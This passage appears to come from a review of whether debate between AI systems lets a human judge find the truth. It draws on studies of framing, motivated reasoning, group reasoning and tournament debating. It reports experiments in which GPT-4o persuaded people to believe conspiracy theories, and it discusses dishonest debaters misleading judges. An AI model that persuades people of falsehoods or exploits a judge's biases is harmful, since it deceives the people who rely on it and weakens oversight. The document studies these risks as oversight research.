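But the judge may not need an expert's knowledge. Hans recounts a trade secrets case, described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complicated chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. All but one still favoured sensible verdicts, because a fair decision didn't depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Similarly, the patient who can read the warning on the packet doesn't need an expert's knowledge. When no such check exists, an honest debater can at least restate the dispute in plain words. In the PCB trial, distinguished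 credentials gave no advantage when the expert himself spoke plainly, but a debater who benefits from jargon has no reason to do the same.

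## Does hearing both sides undo framing and motivated reasoning?

An opponent can answer a misleading description by describing the same fact differently. If the reassuring adviser says that 99 patients in 100 have no bleed, the cautious adviser can point out that one in 100 does, and the patient can see without medical training that the two figures mean the same thing. Framing effects should therefore be among the easier biases for debate to remove. Motivated reasoning is harder to remove, because a patient who wants to take the tablets can listen carefully to both advisers and still hold them to different standards.

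### When opposing frames cancel

The standard demonstration of framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), who asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option.

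Missing information could explain some of this gap. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* notes that the size and even the direction of such effects depend on how completely each version describes the options. But as its title indicates, the effect persists when the descriptions are complete.

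James Druckman (2004) added competition to problems of this kind. Some people read one version and then the opposite version before choosing. Others discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same version or different ones. Reading both versions, or talking to people who had read the other one, greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. Discussion among people who had read the same version was much less effective, so the benefit came mainly from exposure to the other version, not from thinking or talking for longer.

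In politics, "framing" often means stressing one consideration over another, which changes the content of the message as well as its wording. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% said yes when the question opened with the importance of free speech, and 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. When people heard both considerations, their answers tended to match the values they already held.

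Sniderman and Theriault saw this as good news for democracy, and it is when the question is about values. It is less encouraging when the question has a correct answer, because cancelling the frames leaves a judge's existing bias in place.

### When the stronger frame wins

Opposing frames can differ in strength. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) first asked people to rate how persuasive they found arguments about a plan to limit building around a city. The raters were persuaded by the arguments that the plan would preserve open space and that it would raise housing costs. They were less persuaded by the arguments that it would build a stronger community and that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide. Chong and Druckman then gave other people different combinations of these arguments.

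Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had read no argument. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one twice, and a weak argument sometimes backfired when a strong one opposed it. The result on repetition is encouraging because it suggests a debater can't make up for a poor argument by restating it. Experiments on illusory truth found that repetition can make an isolated statement feel truer, but here people could compare the repeated argument with a better one.

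However, a strong frame in these experiments is just one that people find persuasive. Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame need not be a better argument, and that a communicator can build one from exaggerations or lies that play on people's fears. These ratings of strength have the same weakness that Daniel O'Keefe found in Petty and Cacioppo's "strong" arguments. If the false answer in a debate has the more appealing frame, competition will help it win.

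Some frames also have an advantage unrelated to the quality of the argument. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, told American adults about a state governor running for re-election after budget cuts that threatened 10,000 jobs. Some read that the governor had saved 40% of the jobs, and others that 60% had been lost. Everyone rated the candidates, read the other description, and rated the candidates again.

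Among people who did not know the candidates' parties, switching from jobs saved to jobs lost moved preferences by 20.0 points on average. Switching from jobs lost to jobs saved moved them by 12.2 points, although both groups had seen the same two figures by the end. Naming the parties did not significantly change this asymmetry. The larger number always described the loss, which may explain some of the difference. The first rating may also have mattered, because it committed people to a view before they saw the second description, whereas Druckman's participants saw both before choosing.

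*Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* adds that a positive first description somewhat weakens a later negative one, and that the advantage of the negative description shrinks when the second message concerns a different object. Both sides in a debate discuss the same object, so an alarming description could keep some of its influence after the opponent has reworded it. That would help the honest adviser in the ibuprofen case, but it would equally help a dishonest adviser if the tablets were safe.

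Across the literature, opposition seems to weaken framing. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes in general, but small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed. That small average could still include large effects in cases where one frame was much stronger than the other, and a debater would try to create such cases.

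Party loyalty can also stop the stronger argument from winning. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people the same competing arguments about oil drilling and immigration, but varied whether the political parties appeared far apart or fairly close on the issue. When the parties seemed close, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in the resulting opinion.

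### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The best-known experiment on how people treat evidence they dislike is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 Stanford students. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that found the opposite. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method, then criticisms of the method and the researchers' replies.

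Lord and colleagues invented two studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The results were swapped so that each method supported deterrence for half the students. Students judged the study that agreed with them to be more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used, a pattern known as biased assimilation. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed, although everyone had read equally mixed evidence.

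The experiment is worrying for debate because students moved a little towards each study's conclusion when they saw only the result, then moved back once they had read the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the finding they disliked. An AI debater's objections could likewise give a judge who wants to reject the honest side's evidence a reason to do so, without the judge having to think of a flaw.

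Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) reached similar conclusions with students who read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments on their own side as stronger, even though Taber and Lodge had asked them to put their feelings aside and be fair. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections to them. When they chose what to read from a list that named only each argument's source, they tended to pick sources on their own side. Students with strong opinions and those who knew most about politics ended up with more extreme attitudes.

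Debate would prevent only one of these habits. A judge who has to hear both sides can't avoid arguments against her own view, but she can still look harder for flaws in one side's case than in the other's. The result for knowledgeable students also suggests that choosing better-informed judges might not help, because they are better at finding objections to what they would rather not believe.

### Did people really become more extreme?

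Biased assimilation has held up well. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments in which American liberals and conservatives judged information that either supported or challenged their politics. Both groups rated the same kind of information more favourably when it supported their side, and the bias was about equally strong in each group (a correlation of roughly 0.25).

The claim that balanced evidence drives people further apart has held up less well. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than comparing attitudes measured before and after the reading, and people may answer that question by reporting which side they are on. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) again found biased assimilation, but little sign of general polarisation when they measured attitudes directly. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) found that polarisation was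 one of several responses to mixed evidence, and not the usual one.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group, and every student read both studies, so it could not show what either study did by itself. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock corrected this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which reports three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They randomly assigned people to read evidence for one side, evidence for the other, or no evidence. In the death penalty experiment, some people read one study of each kind, as the Stanford students had. They found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more firmly.

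Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) extends the argument to many more survey experiments. In his account, information shifts people's views slightly towards the position it supports, by about the same amount for supporters and opponents. Democrats and Republicans who read the same article both move towards its conclusion and remain about as far apart as before.

The additive model predicts that equally strong evidence from both sides leaves a judge's initial leaning unchanged. Suppose one judge gives an answer a 20% chance of being right and another gives it 80%, and both then hear evidence that adds 1.0 to the log-odds. The first judge moves to about 40% and the second to about 92%. Both have given the evidence its full weight, but they still disagree about which answer is more likely. If the opponent then presents equally strong evidence for the other side, the judges return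 to 20% and 80%.

Coppock's findings remove one serious worry about debate, that an honest argument might make a mistaken judge more stubborn. But they do not show that hearing both sides corrects the mistake, because the honest side still needs enough extra evidence to outweigh it.

These experiments also have limits as evidence about strongly motivated judges. Most gave people a short message about public policies in which they had little personal stake. Even if supporters and opponents respond equally to a message, both could be giving it less weight than it deserves.

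### Can an unbiased judge look biased?

It can be reasonable to judge a study partly by its conclusion. A sensible reader would doubt a study reporting that ordinary tap water cures cancer. We should therefore expect people with different beliefs to disagree about which studies are good, even if nobody is reasoning badly.

Suppose a patient is 90% sure that ibuprofen is safe for her. She thinks that any given study is as likely to be sound as unsound, that a sound one gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. By her reckoning, a sound study has only an 18% chance of reporting danger (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 50% for an unsound one. When a study does report danger, Bayes' rule gives

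P(sound | reports danger) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%

The same calculation gives 62% for a study that reports safety. In this example, the patient has no preference about what turns out to be true, but her ratings would look just like biased assimilation.

Her beliefs would not polarise, though. The study that reports danger lowers her confidence from 90% to 79%, and an equally good study that reports safety raises it back to 90%. In this simple case, it is rational to give biased ratings but not to become more extreme after balanced evidence. But *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows that rational people can move apart after seeing the same evidence if they hold different background beliefs about what it means.

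Studying people who expect one outcome but want another can help separate motivated reasoning from a reasonable use of prior beliefs. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay (2017) asked people which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win, then showed them polling evidence that favoured one of the two. People revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. Whether the evidence matched their expectations made little difference. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the death penalty experiment, because a rational forecaster has no reason to treat welcome news as more reliable.

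In a debate, the truth of a judge's starting belief matters more than her rationality. The patient in the example follows Bayes' rule, but she is wrong about ibuprofen. The honest adviser would need three separate, unopposed studies that report danger to bring her confidence below 50%. An opponent who can answer each study with an equally convincing one would keep her at 90% indefinitely.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

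If people keep false beliefs mostly because they want to, good evidence should have little effect on believers in conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change some of their minds over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated.

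The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. In later experiments, the same researchers changed the model's instructions to find out what made the conversations work (*Just the Facts*, 2025). The effect largely disappeared when the model could not use facts and evidence.

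This suggests that many believers lacked information more than they lacked the will to use it. Few people know enough engineering to answer a specific claim about how the World Trade Center fell, and general reassurance from an expert doesn't answer it. The model could respond to the particular evidence each person gave. But most people kept much of their belief, and those who agree to discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI may be easier to persuade than those who refuse.

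The 2024 experiment also tested only accurate persuasion. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version without safety restrictions increased belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. People also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. So this kind of dialogue doesn't automatically favour true claims, at least among people who start undecided and hear only one side.

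Two findings are more encouraging. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, which implies that the false side relied on claims an opponent could have challenged. And people who had been talked into a theory lost their new belief after a second conversation corrected the first. The correction came last and went unanswered, so recency may explain some of its effect. In a debate, the other side could reply.

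Opposition therefore counters framing better than it counters motivated reasoning. It works best against framing when both descriptions concern the same facts, neither is much more appealing, and the judge hears both before committing to a view. A judge who discounts evidence she dislikes will probably keep discounting it when a second debater joins, though she will usually still move towards whichever side has shown her more evidence. In the conspiracy dialogues, people also explained why they held their beliefs before the model tried to change their minds. Many debates leave this step out, so an honest debater facing a silent judge has to guess which mistaken belief to answer.

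## Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

People who judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion seem badly suited to deciding debates. In *Why do humans reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) explain such findings more hopefully, arguing that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments and that people do badly in many experiments because they have to reason alone.

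### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber's theory starts from the problem that listeners can learn a great deal from other people, but speakers sometimes gain by deceiving them. Listeners therefore consider how far to trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. This makes it hard for an honest speaker to convince a distrustful listener of something surprising. Her best option is to start from premises the listener accepts and show that accepting them while rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent. According to the theory, the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments of this kind.

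The theory predicts that a speaker who wants to persuade will look for reasons on her own side, which is one form of confirmation bias. She can also be lazy and open with a weak argument, because a listener who isn't persuaded will usually say why, and she can then improve it. The theory also predicts that listeners will be more demanding, since accepting a bad argument may leave them with a false belief.

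If this is right, debate divides the work sensibly. The debaters produce the arguments, a task in which bias is expected and even useful, and the judge evaluates them. The patient on blood thinners might reason poorly about ibuprofen by herself but still compare two advisers' arguments well. In Irving and Askell's terms, she could be above the threshold at which debate starts to help.

### Groups that solve what individuals cannot

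The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

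In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to college students. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the small groups that discussed it. Once one member of a group understands the solution to such a problem, the others usually come to accept it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

That cannot be the whole explanation. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five has only about a 38% chance of including someone who would. Many groups must have worked out the answer together, which Mercier and Sperber note they can do by combining the correct parts of several partly wrong answers. A debate judge who only listens can recognise a solution but can't help build one, so the 75% probably overstates how well she would do.

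Mercier and Sperber argue that the groups didn't just defer to their cleverest member, because the transcripts show that most people changed their minds only when thoroughly convinced that their first answer was wrong. They also doubt that extra effort explains the groups' results, since paying people, even large amounts, generally fails to improve their reasoning. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

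### Arguments against confidence

A group might also follow whoever sounds most confident. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but so did 7 of 12 pairs when it was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

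After answering, each student read one argument from an earlier participant. The researchers had transcribed the arguments from speech and chosen ones without phrases like "it's obvious", so they showed no sign of the speaker's confidence. Of the students who had answered wrongly and then read an argument for the right answer, 45% switched to it. No student who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer.

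In another experiment, the most confident people were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. When groups of adults and of ten-year-olds discussed similar problems, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those who changed their minds later solved new problems of the same type, which suggests they had understood the argument.

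The test proposed at the start was whether debate corrects more mistaken judges than it misleads correct ones. Correcting 45% and misleading none is an excellent result by that test, but the problems made it easier to achieve. Someone who knows that the ball costs 5 cents has probably already considered 10 cents and rejected it, so she learns nothing new from an argument for 10 cents. The false arguments also came from people who had made an honest mistake, and nobody had searched for the most misleading case. Even so, mistaken students did not adopt the right answer in more than half the cases, after reading a correct argument that takes seconds to check.

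Trouche and colleagues chose these problems because arguments were most likely to outweigh confidence on them. They point out that if confidence had prevailed on these problems, it would probably matter at least as much on less clear-cut questions. But the success of arguments here doesn't show that they would also prevail on those questions.

### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared making arguments with judging them by having people evaluate their own arguments as if a stranger had made them. They asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems online and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer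 and reason as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's.

Of the 108 people in the main analysis, none of whom had noticed the switch, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, produced almost the same pattern. In that experiment, people also gave a quick answer before giving their reasons, and having to give reasons did not improve their answers. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

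The 56% is weaker evidence of good judgment than the gap between 66% and 41%, since some people may simply have stood by the answer they believed was theirs. That would not distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. The gap is still modest, as people accepted 59% of the valid arguments and 34% of the invalid ones. If half of all arguments were valid, an argument accepted by a judge with these rates would have about a 63% chance of being valid.

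About half the participants noticed the trick and were left out of the analysis. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that they tended to have done well on the problems, so the others may just not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why the others failed to recognise their own arguments, but not easily why they were better at spotting the invalid ones.

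Trouche and colleagues say that people examine an argument thoroughly mainly when they disagree with its conclusion, and only superficially when they agree. This part of the theory is less encouraging for debate. A patient who believes that ibuprofen is harmless would look hard at the cautious adviser's case, which might hold up, but would miss errors in the reassuring adviser's case unless the cautious adviser pointed them out.

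### Everyday arguments about politics

Logic problems have answers that people can prove to each other. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann (2026) instead studied arguments like those on social media. Participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected the ratings more. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality in the first of the three experiments.

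Some of the bad arguments in the third experiment contradicted themselves, mixing evidence for the conclusion with evidence against it. The researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning versions from essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that matched their politics.

How much belief outweighs quality depends on how bad the bad arguments are. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 152 Americans. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed an argument's rating by 1.95 points on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 1.45 points more than those that relied on an authority's endorsement, but only 0.79 points more than self-contradictory ones. Belief therefore mattered 1.3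 times as much as quality in the first comparison and 2.5 times as much in the second.

The two effects are roughly additive, so we can use these averages to estimate when belief would reverse a judge's preference. A judge with the strongest possible view would rate an appeal to authority for her own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side, while a judge one step from neutral would rate the good argument about 0.8 points higher. This is a reason to choose judges who don't already have strong opinions on the question.

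The results also fit poorly with the idea that people are lazy only about arguments they agree with. In the 2024 experiment, participants distinguished good arguments from bad ones about equally well whether or not they agreed with the conclusion, and agreement raised their ratings of all types of argument by a similar amount. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, found the same with 112 people. As far as such ratings can show, this pattern is more like the additive model's fixed bias, which enough good evidence can outweigh, than a habit of discounting one side's evidence.

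It can be rational to let beliefs influence these ratings, as in the earlier example of the patient reading drug studies. Participants also read each argument without a reply. In a debate, an opponent could point out that an argument contradicts itself, which readers might otherwise overlook.

### Does it matter how reasoning evolved?

Critics have questioned the evolutionary part of the theory. Some accept that reasoning may have begun as a tool for argument but think people later came to use it for private reflection and important decisions. Others hold that its purpose was always to find the truth as a group. A third possibility is that logical reasoning is largely a cultural invention that grew out of public argument, and that people have to learn it.

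Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can have several benefits. They compare it to the human foot, which allows both walking and running but is better adapted to walking. They say solitary reasoning sometimes corrects a mistaken intuition, but too rarely to explain why the ability evolved or why it is so biased. They also anticipate the objection that their theory is a "just so story", and reply that experiments could refute its predictions. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) adds that evolution is unlikely to have produced an all-purpose ability to correct mistaken intuitions.

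The experiments don't settle this dispute, because people would also reason well in groups under most of the rival accounts. Mercier and Sperber say that people's skill at arguing is compatible with other views of what reasoning is for. Debate needs judges who evaluate arguments well, whatever the origin of the skill. The origin would matter more when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. If people's defences against bad arguments evolved in disputes with other people, they may not work as well against a system that has learned from many thousands of verdicts.

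### From a discussion to a debate

Members of a discussion group can interrupt, ask what a word means, and explain why they are not convinced. Under the theory, speakers can be lazy because listeners will push them to do better. A judge who can only listen gets an answer to her objection only if a debater anticipates it. A single written argument was often enough for the Paris students, so listeners can sometimes manage without replying. Still, letting judges ask questions seems an easy way to bring debate closer to the conditions in which people reason well.

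The difference in motives is harder to remove. Mercier concludes that discussion improves performance when people disagree but have common incentives, such as all wanting to solve a puzzle. A member who sees that she is wrong can then change sides. In a debate with assigned sides, the debater with the false answer has no reason to concede and can keep producing arguments until the last turn. Partisanship alone is not the problem, since the theory predicts that speakers will be one-sided. But the successful experiments exposed listeners to sincere mistakes, which are probably easier to detect than arguments designed to mislead.

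### Which questions can the judge be trusted with?

"Truth wins" applies to questions with a demonstrable answer, one that people can show to be correct using shared mathematics, logic or language. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis add that whoever has the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. On other questions, confidence has more influence. Asher Koriat (2012) found that, for questions of perception and general knowledge, weighting each member's individual answer by their confidence reproduced the outcome of a group discussion.

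People also seem to depend less on who is speaking when they can follow the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's status to affect how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument, but not what they conclude if the effort is the same. In an experiment they describe, people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments similarly whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. In the PCB trial, by contrast, an expert's credentials had a large effect when jurors struggled to follow the testimony.

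The theory therefore gives good reason to trust a judge when she can recognise the decisive step once someone points it out, such as an error in a sum, a contradiction, or a quotation she can look up. It gives much less reason to trust her when she has to make a forecast, weigh many pros and cons, or decide whether a premise outside her knowledge is true.

Many questions contain both kinds of step. In the ibuprofen case, an honest debater should try to narrow the dispute to the wording on the packet, while a dishonest one has a strong incentive to keep it on the pharmacology. If the packet doesn't mention blood thinners, the patient has to weigh two technical arguments, and experiments with cards and baseball bats provide little evidence of how well she will do that.

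## What does competitive debating show about skill and truth?

Debating competitions resemble AI debate in that students argue as hard as they can for sides they may think are wrong. Nobody did this in the experiments on reasoning groups. As in AI debate, a judge chooses the winner, and in competitions the judges are experienced. Competitions therefore show how skilled advocates behave in front of trained judges, but they are much less informative about whether the truth tends to win.

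### How a tournament debate works

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format. Organisers announce a motion, for example that it is in Taiwan's interests to pursue friendlier ties with China. They assign two teams of two to the Government side, which supports the motion, and two to the Opposition. The teams have 15 minutes to prepare, without coaches or the internet. The eight speakers then give seven-minute speeches, alternating between the sides, and opponents may interrupt with brief questions. Judges rank the four teams, giving three points for first place and none for last, so each team also competes against the other team on its own side.

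The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), for secondary-school students, has one team on each side, while Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American format, has one speaker on each side. In the version run by NCFCA (2025), a US league, organisers assign the sides and each debater argues both during a tournament.

Judges have to decide who was more persuasive. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, first compiled for the 2015 championship, tells them to judge this as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, rather than by who persuaded them personally. This imaginary person follows the news, lacks specialist knowledge, has no settled view on the motion and does not fall for fallacies. The manual acknowledges that few real people, if any, are like this. WUDC has revised the manual since, most recently for 2026, and WSDC also uses the ordinary intelligent voter to train its judges.

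Under the 2015 rules, judges reward plausible reasons that a speaker explains clearly. Style counts only if it helps convey a reason, and judges should give no credit for the number of arguments, their cleverness or a speaker's familiar accent. They also may not reward rabble-rousing on the grounds that it would have persuaded an ordinary voter.

WUDC's *Training Resources* lists a five-part course for new judges. In the United States, the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) has judges explain their decisions by referring to arguments made in the debate, according to its *Judging Debate*. On the NSDA's *Big Questions Debate Ballot*, judges must also write why each side might have won, to help reduce bias.

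### Why the winner may be wrong

Suppose a toxicologist judges a debate on whether people who take blood thinners can safely use ibuprofen. She knows that the combination can cause bleeding, but the speaker arguing that it is unsafe discusses only kidney damage, and does so badly. She has to set her specialist knowledge aside, so she may have to vote for the side she knows is wrong. Under WUDC's rules, judges keep to what the speakers said unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible, so a claim that only a specialist would recognise as false stands until an opponent challenges it.

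Requiring judges to set aside their own views is sensible in a contest. If they voted for the side they already agreed with, the draw for sides would often decide the result. But a judge who sets aside her biases in this way also sets aside her correct beliefs, so a win shows at most that one team argued better. The judge of an AI debate is trying to find the right answer and should use everything she knows.

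Debate judges may also fail to follow the instruction, as trial judges often failed to ignore inadmissible information when they had to. *The "dirty slate"*, a 2005 Texas Tech University thesis, found signs of political bias in tournament results and in a survey about judging.

### What else affects the results

At the 2023 world championship, teams debated nine motions before the knockout stage, with 64 debates on each. If side and speaking order made no difference, every position would average about 1.5 points. The actual averages, calculated from WUDC's *Motion Statistics*, were:

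| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening team | 1.48 | 1.75 |
| Closing team | 1.32 | 1.45 |

A team's points equal the number of teams it beat, so these averages mean that an Opposition team finished above a given Government team about 55% of the time. On the Taiwan motion, it did so 71% of the time. With 576 debates in total, even the smaller advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

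The figures don't show why opposition teams had an advantage. Those teams may have had better arguments, judges may have found their conclusions easier to believe, or criticising a proposal may be easier than defending one. Closing teams did worse than opening teams on eight of the nine motions, so speaking later didn't help much. But this is poor evidence of a primacy effect, because closing teams have to find new arguments after the opening teams have used the obvious ones.

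WSDC's *Motion Statistics* for 2025 also include some uneven results. The Opposition won 18 of 28 debates on whether Panama should stop using the US dollar, and the Proposition won 19 of 29 on celebrity feuds. But splits this uneven are fairly common by chance with so few debates.

Judges' decisions are also noisy. *Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024, lists "considerable randomness in calls" among the reasons why team points, which teams earn from their rankings in debates, are an unreliable measure. The marks judges gave individual speeches predicted the results of knockout rounds better than team points did. In simulations of an event like the 2024 world championship, with unbiased judges, one fairly strong team undeservedly missed the knockout stage more than 40% of the time. If a good team can be misplaced that often after nine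 debates, the verdict in a single debate is weak evidence even of who argued better.

Who is speaking may also influence judges. At 14 European and world championships between 2001 and 2013, men scored an average of 1.2 more points per round than women. Biased judging could explain this gap, but so could differences in experience. *Summary for Debaters* found that speech marks were essentially no more biased than team points against people who speak English as a second language, but this comparison would miss a bias that affected both equally.

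Speed can also win a debate without making any argument better. In American policy debate, many speakers talk too fast for an untrained listener to follow. Spreading, as this is called, lets them make more arguments than the opponent has time to answer, and judges often treat an unanswered argument as conceded. If a claim takes ten seconds to make and thirty to refute, a seven-minute speech has room for 42 claims, and a reply of the same length can refute only 14. WUDC discourages spreading by telling judges that they cannot find an argument persuasive if they cannot understand it. In a written AI debate, the judge can read at her own pace, but a word limit can still prevent an honest debater from answering every claim.

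### Debaters who come to believe their side

People who argue for a side they drew at random tend to start believing it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. Just before each debate, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true and could win money for accuracy. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British survey respondents thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without routine border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.

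Before the debaters learned the motions, the two sides had the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those who had to support the motion rated factual claims that favored it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

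An hour of debate did not close either gap. The factual gap fell to 5.1 points, which was not a statistically significant change. At the two online tournaments, where Schwardmann and colleagues asked about confidence again, the confidence gap rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points, which was also not significant. The debaters had taken in what their opponents said, since the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

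Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points for the more experienced debaters and about 10 for the others, but experience did not reduce the gap in confidence. Tournament judges expected the bias and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so the debating community seems aware of the problem but unable to avoid it.

Part of the explanation is that debaters prepared about one more argument for their own side than for the other. They then seem to have judged the motion by these arguments, without allowing for how they had chosen them.

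Self-persuasion makes sincerity a worse guide for the judge. Suppose speakers with a true case sound sincere 90% of the time. If speakers with a false case sound sincere only 45% of the time, a sincere tone doubles the odds that a speaker is right. If they have talked themselves into their case and sound sincere 90% of the time too, the judge learns nothing from the tone. Such speakers can mislead without lying, like the forensic experts who favoured the side they thought had hired them.

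Self-belief may also make people more persuasive. In *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe an experiment in which people judged their own performance in an intellectual test. People became more confident when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Raising people's confidence made them more persuasive, through both what they said and how they behaved. The evidence from tournaments is weaker. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

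Irving and Askell had warned that AI debaters may not give themselves away by hesitation or tone. The tournament results suggest that these signs are unreliable even in people, so judges lose less than they might think by reading a transcript instead of watching a speaker.

### Can language models score a speech as people do?

Tournament judging is slow and expensive, as human judging of AI debates would be. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested whether language models could do a similar job. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging 614 words each. Human experts had given 152 of them, and automated systems, including IBM's Project Debater, which was built to debate people, had written or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side, and 23 models then did the same.

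Some models, including Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave them lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5, close to what human raters gave them, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

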